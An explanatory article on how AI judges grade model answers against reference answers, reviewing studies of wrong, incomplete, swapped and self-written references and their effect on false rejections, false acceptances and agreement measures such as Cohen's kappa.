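# AI judges given wrong or incomplete reference answers

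## How an AI judge uses a reference answer

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another language model. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to compute the rewards they use to train new models. The judge receives the question and the answer being graded (the response), and often a reference answer (the reference), which whoever built the test supplies as correct. A benchmark's references together form its answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. When a reference is wrong, the judge must still give a verdict, and it can either follow the reference or overrule it based on its own knowledge, meaning what the model would answer without the reference.

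Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means large language model), and introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. Human grading was too slow and costly for their purpose, and simple programs grade free text poorly. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that text patterns still failed to extract any answer from 94.1% of one small model's responses on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared a rule-based checker for mathematics with AI judges on responses that human annotators had labelled, half of them correct. The checker gave the right verdict on 86% of numerical answers but only 52% of short text answers, barely better than chance. The best AI judge was right on 98% of the numerical answers and 91% of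 the short text answers.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's input has four parts: the question, the reference, the response and a set of instructions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the procedure as

v = LLM(q, r, c)

where q is the question, r the reference, c the response (they call it the candidate answer) and v the verdict. The instructions settle what counts as a match and what form the verdict takes. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, told their judges to compare the response with the reference, identify any mistakes, explain the assessment and finish with either "Correct" or "Incorrect". Their prompt also contained the sentence "The reference answer is always correct." Other prompts ask for a score from 1 to 10, or show two responses and ask which is better.

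A judge without a reference answer has to solve the question itself, which Zheng and colleagues showed is unreliable even on easy questions. In one of their questions, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered correctly on its own. When it had to compare two responses, $115 and $295, it calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but wrongly added them up to $295 and approved the $295 response.

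Across ten mathematics questions, with each pair of responses shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself, separately and without seeing the responses. A reference written this way helps keep the response from influencing the judge, but it contains any mistake that the model makes when working alone.

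### The triangle example and the two standards of accuracy

One question in MT-Bench asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3. Two of the sides meet at a right angle at the origin, with lengths √2 and 3√2, and half their product is 3. The benchmark's reference says 0. Krumdick and colleagues reproduce its working, which begins with a correct formula:

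Area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

Substituting the corners' coordinates gives terms of 0, −3 and −3, so the triangle's area is ½ × 6 = 3. The reference wrongly gives the middle term as +3, which makes the terms cancel and leads to the conclusion that the three points lie on one line.

Suppose one model responds "3" and another responds "0". A judge that follows the reference marks the 3 incorrect and the 0 correct, while a judge that overrules the reference does the opposite. Whether either judge has done well depends on the standard used to evaluate it.

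| Response | What the judge does | Verdict | If the reference (0) counts as true | Given the actual area (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Follows the reference | Incorrect | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Overrules the reference | Correct | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | Follows the reference | Correct | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | Overrules the reference | Incorrect | Wrong | Right |

Reference-based accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct if the reference is assumed to be true. Truth-based accuracy is the share that are correct given the actual answer. On these two responses, the judge that follows the reference scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and the judge that overrules it scores the reverse. A response of 5 would not separate the two judges, because it matches neither the reference nor the actual answer, so "incorrect" is the right verdict under both measures.

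In a real benchmark, most references are right, so reference-based and truth-based accuracy are much closer. Suppose an answer key has 100 references, five of them wrong, and a model answers every question correctly. A judge that always follows the key has a reference-based accuracy of 100% and a truth-based accuracy of 95%. Checking the judge only against the key would not reveal its five errors.

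Researchers have reasons for using either standard. Lee and colleagues use the reference-based one because accepted answers change over time and differ between regions, and some datasets deliberately include counterfactual answers. They conclude that when a protocol defines correctness as agreement with the reference, an ideal judge should rely on the reference rather than its own knowledge. Someone who wants to know whether a model can compute areas needs the truth-based standard, but then somebody has to establish the correct answers. The human annotators in Krumdick and colleagues' study graded every response as if the reference were correct, even if they spotted an error in it, so their labels reflect the truth only because the researchers had corrected or checked the references beforehand.

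### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge makes a false rejection when it marks a correct response incorrect, and a false acceptance when it marks an incorrect response correct. Measured against the correct answer, the judge that follows the triangle reference makes one of each. Studies usually report false rejections as a share of correct responses and false acceptances as a share of incorrect ones. If a judge rejects 3 of 10 correct responses and accepts 9 of 90 incorrect ones, its false rejection rate is 30% and its false acceptance rate is 10%.

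Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured both rates with and without a key in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and they computed the answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded the responses: Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from Anthropic, and two much smaller Qwen3 models. The figures below are truth-based and treat the computed answers as the truth.

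| Judge | Answer key | False acceptance | False rejection | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Supplied | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Withheld | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | Supplied | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-14B | Withheld | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supplied | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-8B | Withheld | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.112 |

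Cohen's kappa, in the last column, is the agreement between two graders corrected for chance. Zero is chance level and 1 is full agreement; negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate that two unrelated graders would reach if each kept its own overall share of "correct" verdicts. Without the key, Claude Opus agreed with the true grades on 84.9% of responses, which sounds respectable. But it marked 23.0% of responses correct, against a true share of 20.4%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.230 × 0.204 + 0.770 × 0.796, or about 66%. Kappa is then (0.849 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), about 0.56. A judge that rejected everything would agree with the true grades on 79.6% of these responses and have a kappa of zero.

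The same figures show how a benchmark score can hide a judge's errors. Without the key, Claude Opus rejected roughly 280 correct responses and accepted roughly 400 incorrect ones. Most of these errors cancelled out, so it overstated the six systems' overall accuracy by less than three points.

Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate these judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the judge scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Chance level is 50%. If a judge gives two correct responses scores of 9 and 4, and two incorrect ones scores of 6 and 2, the correct response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. AUROC also depends on whether correctness is defined by the reference or by the truth. A judge that follows the triangle reference and scores the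 0 above the 3 has an AUROC of 100% by the reference and 0% by the truth.

### Evidence that correct references help

In the perovskite study, every judge did much worse without the answer key. Claude Opus went from near-perfect agreement to rejecting almost a third of the correct responses, and the two Qwen judges fell close to chance. Both Qwen judges ranked a system that answered without looking anything up as the best of the six, although only 4.2% of its responses were correct. Retrieved passages from the scientific literature were a poor substitute for the key. Claude Opus reached a kappa of only 0.576 when given up to eight passages per question, along with the database queries for the one system that ran them. Many of the questions are about medians or trends across hundreds of papers, which a few passages cannot confirm.

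Han and colleagues scored the judge against the same key they had given it, so the 0.982 measures how well Claude Opus compares two answers and doesn't measure whether it would notice an error in the key. The key also came with a tolerance rule (within 1% for a single value, for example), which the judge did not see in the other conditions. Part of the drop may therefore reflect uncertainty about what counted as correct.

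Other experiments also found that judges are more accurate when given a reference. When Yan and colleagues removed the references from the prompts of twelve judges, eleven lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B, one of the best, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The exception was a one-billion-parameter model that did worse than chance with or without references. Accuracy here means agreement with annotators' labels, which record whether a response was correct relative to the reference. Such judgments are used directly in training to reward a reasoning model when its response matches the reference. When the same researchers trained a small model with several different judges, the more accurate judges produced larger gains, and weak ones could leave the model worse than before.

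Krumdick and colleagues used kappa to measure how closely AI judges agreed with human grades on finance, mathematics and reasoning questions. The references had been checked, so agreement with the human grades is a measure of correctness here. For GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, a human-written reference raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.68. The gain was smaller on questions that GPT-4o could answer itself, from 0.46 to 0.59. On questions that it got wrong, a human-written reference raised kappa from 0.21 to 0.67, but a reference written by GPT-4o raised it only to 0.24. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, graded better with human-written references (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own (0.52). References therefore help most on questions that the judge cannot answer itself, which are presumably also the questions on which it is least able to tell that a reference is wrong.

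Gains are smaller where no single answer is correct. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven judges choose the better of two responses to open-ended instructions. They counted a choice as right when it matched human preference, a different standard from the two above. Average accuracy was 72.3% with a basic prompt and no reference. It rose to 74.0% when the prompt included a reference written by GPT-4o but gave little guidance on how to use it, and to 79.1% when the prompt explained in detail how to compare the responses with the reference.

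### Wrong and incomplete references

The triangle reference is a wrong reference: it is false. An incomplete reference is true but omits some correct answers or facts. Suppose a question asks for a number whose square is 9, and the reference is 3. A response of −3 is also correct, and a judge that follows the reference rejects it. It accepts a response of 3, and rightly. On a question like this an incomplete reference leads only to false rejections, while a wrong one can lead to false acceptances as well. (If the question had asked for every such number, a response of 3 alone would be deficient, and the judge would accept it.)

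Reference answers for open-ended tasks are hard to make complete, because no single text contains everything a good response might include. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a reference helped the judge on single-answer questions. On news summaries, showing the judge the source article helped, but adding a correct reference summary undid most of that benefit.

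References also differ in how they came to be wrong. Some experimenters alter them on purpose. Krumdick and colleagues changed the final answer in correct references but kept the style, and Lee and colleagues replaced names and other short answers with different ones. This gives a clean comparison because the judge grades the same response with a right and a wrong reference, and the experimenter knows the true answer. But the experimenter also chooses the errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

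The triangle error is a real one, from a set in which Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of 40 references wrong or inconsistent. Such errors show what judges face in practice, but the true answer can be hard to determine. Even in the computed perovskite key, six of the 755 answers are doubtful because they depend on device records with implausibly high efficiencies. Han and colleagues found 13 such records, at least seven of them from papers on cells built for indoor or dim light. Leaving out the six questions changed kappa by at most 0.005. Whether the six answers are wrong depends on whether the questions about efficiency were meant to include indoor light, which they do not specify.

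## Finance and mathematics questions graded against deliberately wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues also gave their judges deliberately wrong references. Human graders had already established which responses were correct, so the experiment measures how far a wrong reference moves a judge's verdicts away from the truth. All kappa values in this section are truth-based, meaning they compare the judge's verdicts with human grades that rest on checked references, even where the judge was given a wrong one.

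The study first appeared in March 2025. The figures below come from an April 2026 revision, which changed some of the numbers but kept the same judges, all of them models from 2024. Adding newer models would have required another round of expert grading.

### The questions and the human grades

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote and checked 160 finance questions, arranged as 80 two-turn conversations. Each question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. One conversation is about leases under the accounting standard IFRS 16. A business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the question asks how the lease affects its 2023 accounts. The reference spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that to 2023:

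10,500 × 9/12 = 7,875

The business has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, so it records the remaining $4,875 as an accrued expense.

Another 40 questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. On the finance questions, the share of correct responses ranged from 35.0% for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, to 68.1% for GPT-4o. On the MT-Bench questions, it ranged from 50.0% for Gemma to 85.0% for Llama 3.3 70B.

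Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The analysts graded the finance responses, and analysts and researchers graded the MT-Bench ones. A mistake in any part made the whole response incorrect. All three graders agreed on a definite grade for 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure", which left 1,036 responses.

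### Errors in MT-Bench's answer key

GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions. Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of them (37.5%) wrong or inconsistent, although the first version of their paper printed 35%. They call a reference inconsistent when its final answer is correct but its reasoning is invalid, so the share with a false final answer may be lower. The triangle reference, which gives an area of 0, is one of those with a false final answer.

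An inconsistent reference can still lead graders to reject a response with sound reasoning. Under their guidelines, the human graders had to mark a response incorrect if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, even if it reached the same final answer. The researchers therefore rewrote the references to include coherent steps as well as the right answer.

Krumdick and colleagues got the idea of checking the reference answers from the company Inflection AI. Its announcement of a new chatbot model, *Inflection-2.5* (2024), reported that nearly 25% of MT-Bench's reasoning, mathematics and coding examples had incorrect references or questions with flawed premises. This figure is not directly comparable with Krumdick and colleagues' count, because Inflection AI included coding questions and counted faulty questions as well as faulty references. The company released a corrected version,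 on which its model scored more in line with its results on other benchmarks. It had a commercial interest in that finding, but Krumdick and colleagues' separate review confirms that the reference answers had many errors.

MT-Bench's standard procedure gives the judge these references whenever it grades mathematics or reasoning, so the errors could affect any model's score. The benchmark has been widely used. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page lists GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models on it.

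### Five kinds of reference

Five of the six models also served as judges. Gemma 2 2B did not, because it could not reliably produce a verdict in the required format. Each judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. They compared five conditions:

- **Human:** a correct reference that a person had written or corrected.
- **Self-written:** the judge's own answer to the question, which nobody had checked.
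- **None:** no reference at all.
- **Random:** a reference taken from a different question.
- **Wrong:** a human reference that a person had edited to make it false.

To change the final answer, the editors of the wrong references added false information or faulty reasoning. In the lease question, for instance, an editor could count eight months instead of nine, which would make the expense $7,000 and the accrued amount $4,000. (This particular edit is invented for illustration.)

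The four conditions with a reference used the same prompt except for the reference text, so the judge was told that the reference was always correct even when it was false or belonged to another question.

### Agreement with the human grades

The comparison covers only the 139 of the 200 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, because the researchers also wanted to test its answers as references once people had confirmed they were right. The table gives Cohen's kappa across the five judges, first for all verdicts and then split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

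| Reference | All verdicts | Judge's own answer correct | Judge's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed as correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The margins of error in the "all verdicts" column are between 0.06 and 0.08. The random reference and no reference are therefore indistinguishable, while the wrong reference is clearly worse than either. (The random reference's overall figure is higher than both of its subgroup figures. This can happen because kappa is not an average: it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses in each group.)

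GPT-4o's confirmed answers did almost as well as the human references. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it, and that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own.

Without a reference, judges graded much better on questions they could answer themselves (kappa of 0.56) than on questions they could not (0.22). With a wrong reference, judges that had solved the question correctly knew enough to identify the error, but they graded no better than judges that had failed the question.

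### Why correct responses suffer most

With wrong references, the judges made many false rejections and few false acceptances. In the lease question, for example, the correct expense is $7,875, but the edited reference gives $7,000, so a judge that follows the reference rejects a correct response. The judge also rejects $10,500, the wrong answer a model gets if it doesn't adjust for the part-year. It would make a false acceptance only if a response gave $7,000, and a model is unlikely to make exactly the mistake that the editor invented.

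This also affects how to read the kappa of 0.21. A judge that followed every wrong reference would reject almost every response, so its kappa would be close to zero. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 responses are correct, and that the judge accepts 18 of them along with 2 of the 40 incorrect ones. It agrees with the human grades on 18 + 38 = 56 responses. It marks 20% of responses correct, so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.44, and

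κ = (0.56 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.21

These counts are invented, and other combinations would give the same kappa. But they show that a judge with a kappa of 0.21 can reject 70% of correct responses.

Real errors in an answer key may cause more false acceptances than these edited ones did. GPT-4 made its mistake in the triangle question while trying to solve it, and another model could make the same sign error. A judge that followed the key would then accept the wrong answer. People invented the mistakes in this experiment, so it gives little information about such shared errors.

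### Why a nearly right reference does more harm than an irrelevant one

A random reference did not produce the rise in false rejections. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a slightly incorrect reference can be worse than an unrelated one or no reference at all.

The likely reason is that the judge's task is to compare the response with the reference. If the response is about the telephone lease and the reference is about a bond's loan-to-value ratio (the size of a debt relative to the assets behind it), the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, as it would with no reference. The edited lease reference is about the right lease, uses the right method and differs from the response in one number. The judge can mark that number as a mistake, and its prompt states that the reference is correct. Most of the surrounding text is also accurate, so the judge has little reason to doubt the reference.

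This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. It compared only edited references with unrelated ones, whereas a direct test would vary the size and kind of the errors. The unrelated references may also have made grading worse. Among judges that could not answer the question themselves, kappa was 0.09 with an unrelated reference and 0.22 with none. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance.

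### A case in which GPT-4o overruled the reference

Some judges accepted correct responses despite a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues reproduce an example about the difference between annuities and IRAs. An annuity is a financial product that pays its owner a steady income, and an IRA, or individual retirement account, is an American savings account with tax advantages. The wrong reference swapped the two, describing annuities as accounts for holding investments and IRAs as insurance products. It also suggested that IRAs have no contribution limit. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had defined both correctly in its response.

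GPT-4o first compared the two descriptions of annuities, as the prompt required. It noted that they disagreed and attributed the error to the reference, whose description fitted IRAs better. It then rejected the claims that IRAs are insurance products and have no contribution limit. Finally, it found the response's account of the main differences between the two products generally accurate. GPT-4o concluded that the reference contained "significant inaccuracies" and marked the response correct. This verdict was right by the truth-based standard but not by the reference-based one, and it contradicted the prompt's statement that the reference is always correct.

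The researchers saw this behaviour several times, but only in GPT-4o, and they do not say how often it occurred. In most of the other acceptances, the judge reached the right verdict by accident, because it misread the response and the wrong reference as agreeing. Such accidents raise truth-based kappa as much as justifiably overruling the reference does. The 0.21 therefore overstates how often the judges recognised that a reference was wrong.

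The annuity error was probably easy to catch. It reversed two textbook definitions and contradicted common knowledge at several points, and spotting it required no calculation. A judge would have to count the months between April and December and recalculate the expense to catch the invented error in the lease reference.

### References that the judge wrote itself

A judge's own answer can also serve as a wrong reference without anyone altering it. Krumdick and colleagues tested this in pairwise grading, where the judge sees one correct and one incorrect response and chooses the more correct one. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed.

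| Judge | Own answer correct: no reference | Own answer correct: self-written | Own answer wrong: no reference | Own answer wrong: self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

For all five judges, a self-written reference raised kappa on questions the judge had answered correctly, and lowered it or left it unchanged on questions the judge had answered wrongly. Several of these differences are within the margin of error, but the direction is consistent. With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had answered wrongly was 0.83 instead of 0.16. The pattern was less regular when judges graded one response at a time. Llama 3.3, for example, did slightly worse with its own correct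 answers than with no reference.

Self-written references can cause judges to accept incorrect responses, which the edited references rarely did. The judges graded responses from the same group of models, including their own. If GPT-4o answers a question wrongly and then uses that answer as the reference, its own incorrect response will match it. Taken together, the judges accepted incorrect responses more often when the responses were their own, whatever the reference. The gap was especially large with a self-written reference or none. A human reference reduced both the gap and the overall error rates.

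In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven other judges and found a similar dependence on the judge's own ability. In their largest test, three weaker models each answered 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The researchers treated the exam's key as the truth but did not show it to the judges. In one condition, the judge solved the question while looking at the response. In the other, it also received its own earlier answer, written without seeing the response.

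Without the earlier answer, the judges were too lenient, marking 11 to 22 percentage points more responses correct than were correct according to the key. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% at recognising other models' incorrect responses, even on questions they had answered correctly themselves. The eleven judges scored between 78% and 97% on the same task when given their own correct answers as references.

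Self-written references improved a judge's F1 score only if the judge could correctly answer more than half of the MMLU Pro questions. F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that the judge accepts. Lin and colleagues expect the 50% threshold to differ on other datasets. They also measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging a response to it correctly, after accounting for whether the response was right. On MMLU Pro, self-written references raised this correlation from 0.13–0.29 to 0.41–0.59, depending on the judge.

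A self-written reference thus makes the judge's verdict depend more on its own answer. Lin and colleagues point out that if that answer is wrong, the judge may reject a correct response for disagreeing with it. Their prompt did not say that the reference was always correct, and it told the judge to solve the question again before deciding. Solving it again evidently did not remove the effect of a wrong first answer, perhaps because models tend to repeat their own mistakes.

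### How far the results extend

The wrong-reference result is hard to generalise because the prompt stated that the reference is always correct. A judge that rejected a correct response for disagreeing with the reference was therefore following instructions. Krumdick and colleagues repeated part of their study with a reworded prompt and found similar results overall, but they report that comparison only for human references, self-written references and no reference. We still don't know how the judges would have treated a wrong reference if the prompt had allowed for mistakes.

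The subsamples are also small. On questions that Yi 1.5 34B answered correctly, its kappa with human references was 0.43 with one prompt and 0.62 with the other. Modest differences between individual judges may therefore mean little. The drop from 0.46 to 0.21 is more reliable, because it combines five judges and is much larger than the margins of error. It still comes from 139 questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning, most of them written by analysts at a single company.

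Krumdick and colleagues dropped the disputed responses, which were 152 of the 960 in finance and 12 of the 240 on MT-Bench. This made the human grades more reliable but the task less realistic. Their published labels include GPT-4o's response to a follow-up question in a conversation about two kinds of pension plan. One grader marked it correct and the other two were not sure. Another follow-up response, in a conversation about a semiconductor distributor's inventory, received the same three grades. Real benchmarks contain questions like these, and their references may be harder to check than those in the experiment.

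Judges have also become much more capable since 2024. GPT-4o answered the finance questions best of the five judges and was the only one that overruled a reference, which might suggest that stronger models do so more often, though one model is weak evidence. In this experiment, the judges' agreement with the human grades under a wrong reference was equally low whether or not they could answer the question themselves, so greater knowledge alone may not be enough to overcome a wrong reference.

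## Factual questions graded against swapped references

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the judges mostly followed wrong references, and only GPT-4o knowingly overruled any. Lee and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in January 2026, when they gave thirteen judges short factual questions with false references and most of the judges often contradicted the reference. Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure, but the verdicts are correct by the truth-based standard.

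### Four pairings of reference and response

The questions came from four public sets. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, SciQ contains school-level science questions, PopQA asks about well-known and obscure people, places and works, and FreshQA asks about facts that change at different speeds. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of the first three sets and 452 from FreshQA, with answers as of August 2025.

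They replaced each original reference with a false answer, the swapped reference. Language models then wrote one response that asserts the original answer and another that asserts the swapped one. One question asks how many UC schools (campuses of the University of California) there are in the United States. The original reference is 10 and the swapped reference is 126, which gives four pairings:

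| Reference | Response | Verdict that follows the reference | Verdict given the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | There are 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | There are 126 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 10 | Incorrect | Correct |
| 126 | There are 126 | Correct | Incorrect |

A judge needs no knowledge of California to follow the reference here. It only has to see whether two short answers agree.

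The judges were three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. Two of the Qwen models were "thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The judges' instructions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Under these instructions, the reference is the "gold target" and a response that contradicts it is incorrect. Unlike Krumdick and colleagues' prompt, the instructions do not state that the reference is always correct.

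### Four kinds of swap

Lee and colleagues chose the false answers in several ways, to see which ones judges would resist.

| Swap | Question | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | How many UC schools are there in the United States? | 10 | 126 |
| Plausible | Iceland is made up of a series of what? | Volcanoes | Glaciers |
| Popularity (famous person) | Who played the Elephant Man in the film? | John Hurt | Dwayne Johnson |
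| Popularity (little-known person) | Who is the father of Ramkarpal Singh? | Karpal Singh | Jeong Ji-u |
| Judge knowledge (GPT-4o) | Which word means separation of church and state? | Separationism | Secularism |

In the published examples, a random swap replaces an answer with another of the same type, such as a number with a number or a person with a person. The result can still be nonsense. In one swapped reference, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Bing Russell, an American actor.

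For the plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote mistakes that a person might make. Lee and colleagues then asked all thirteen judges whether each substitute was the right answer, and kept only those that every judge rejected. A judge that accepts one of these answers during grading is therefore accepting an answer it rejected when asked directly.

The popularity swaps apply only where the answer is a person, which left 359 questions from NQ-Open and 585 from PopQA. The judge-knowledge swap uses questions where the judge's own answer differs from the original reference, and replaces that reference with the judge's answer.

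### Accuracy before and after a random swap

GPT-4o's reference-based accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random swaps. GPT-5's accuracy on NQ-Open fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%. On SciQ, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.7% to 49.3%, while its thinking version fell only from 99.3% to 84.5%.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models followed the reference less closely. Reference-based accuracy on swapped SciQ items was 57.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 45.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 35.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

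These figures convert easily into truth-based accuracy, although Lee and colleagues do not stress the point. If the original answer is true and the swapped one false, every verdict on a swapped item that is right by the reference is wrong in fact, and the reverse. So for swapped items

truth-based accuracy = 100% − reference-based accuracy

GPT-5's truth-based accuracy is therefore about 4% on swapped NQ-Open items, and GPT-4o's is about 50% on swapped SciQ items. GPT-5 has the lowest truth-based accuracy of the judges in the study, even though it agrees most often with the swapped references.

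Strictly, the subtraction gives an upper limit, because SimpleQA's instructions also allow the verdict "not attempted", which would be wrong by both standards here. Such verdicts should be rare, since every response states a definite answer. Some of the original answers are also false. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, audited the reference lists of 52 questions from NQ-Open and two similar sets, and found 11 of them partly wrong. When the original answer is false, a judge may be right to reject a response that gives it.

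The conversion applies only to the swapped items, and a real answer key mixes right and wrong references. Suppose that 5% of a key's references are wrong and that GPT-4o treats them as it treated random swaps on SciQ. Its truth-based accuracy over the whole key would be

0.95 × 98.5% + 0.05 × 50.2% ≈ 96.1%

A judge that always followed the same key would score 95%, while GPT-4o would score 95.2% if the errors were like the plausible swaps. GPT-4o's contradictions of the reference would therefore add only 0.2 percentage points to the evaluation's overall accuracy.

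### Which verdicts the judges got wrong

A judge can behave quite differently on the two pairings, and an average over them would not show this. The table below therefore lists each pairing separately for SciQ with random swaps, using Lee and colleagues' appendix. A judge that always followed the swapped reference would reject every true response and accept every false one, scoring 100% in each of the first two columns.

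| Judge | True responses rejected | False responses accepted | Reference-based accuracy | Truth-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 83.9% | 14.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 74.6% | 94.4% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 91.2% | 18.3% | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
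| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% | 64.9% |

GPT-4o rejected most responses. It accepted 14.5% of the true ones and 14.0% of the false ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which responses were correct. Its truth-based accuracy was 50%, the same as a judge would get by rejecting every response without reading it. GPT-4o seems to have accepted a response only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it, and the two almost never agree when the reference is randomly swapped.

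The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B did nearly the opposite, accepting 76% of the true responses, which contradicted the reference, and 93% of the false ones, which matched it. The version without thinking rejected most responses of both kinds. The two versions' reference-based accuracies differ by less than four points, so the averages alone don't show how much thinking changed this model's judgments.

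Among the judges in the table, only Qwen-2.5-72B accepted true responses at a clearly higher rate than false ones (77% versus 47%). It still misjudged about a third of the swapped items.

This breakdown also brings the study closer to Krumdick and colleagues' results, where most of the harm came from false rejections. Lee and colleagues test the same situation when they pair a swapped reference with a true response, and GPT-4o rejected it in 91.7% of cases on NQ-Open, 85.5% on SciQ, 98.5% on PopQA and 94.0% on FreshQA. GPT-4o's low reported accuracy comes mostly from false responses that repeat the swapped answer, such as naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, which real models would seldom give.

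Later papers have summarised the finding too broadly. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as showing that judges given a wrong reference reject answers that match that reference. That is true of GPT-4o with randomly swapped references, but GPT-5 accepted at least 98.5% of such answers on every question set. The paper's own judges, which assessed software commands, favoured whatever value their input contained.

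### How the judge's own knowledge leads it to overrule

Lee and colleagues attribute the overruling to the judge's own knowledge. They measure the extent of the overruling by the gap between reference-based accuracy with the original references and with the swapped ones. A gap of zero means the swap did not change accuracy.

Judges overruled absurd references much more often than believable ones. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible ones. Most of the change came from false responses. GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of them with random swaps and 60.5% with plausible ones. It also rejected somewhat more of the true responses with plausible swaps, 93.7% instead of 85.5%. By the truth-based standard, its accuracy was 50% with random swaps and 23% with plausible ones. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a nearly right reference did more harm than an irrelevant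 one.

The gap was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one. A model has probably learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson, including that he did not play the Elephant Man. It has probably learned little about Jeong Ji-u, so it has less information that could contradict the claim that he is someone's father.

FreshQA labels each question by how quickly its answer is likely to go out of date. The gap was larger for facts that never change and small for those that change fast. A stable fact appears many times in a model's training data, always with the same answer, whereas a fast-changing fact appears with several answers from different dates.

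When the swapped reference was the answer the judge would have given, the gap was close to zero. The judges therefore have trouble because the new reference contradicts their own answer, not because the reference was swapped.

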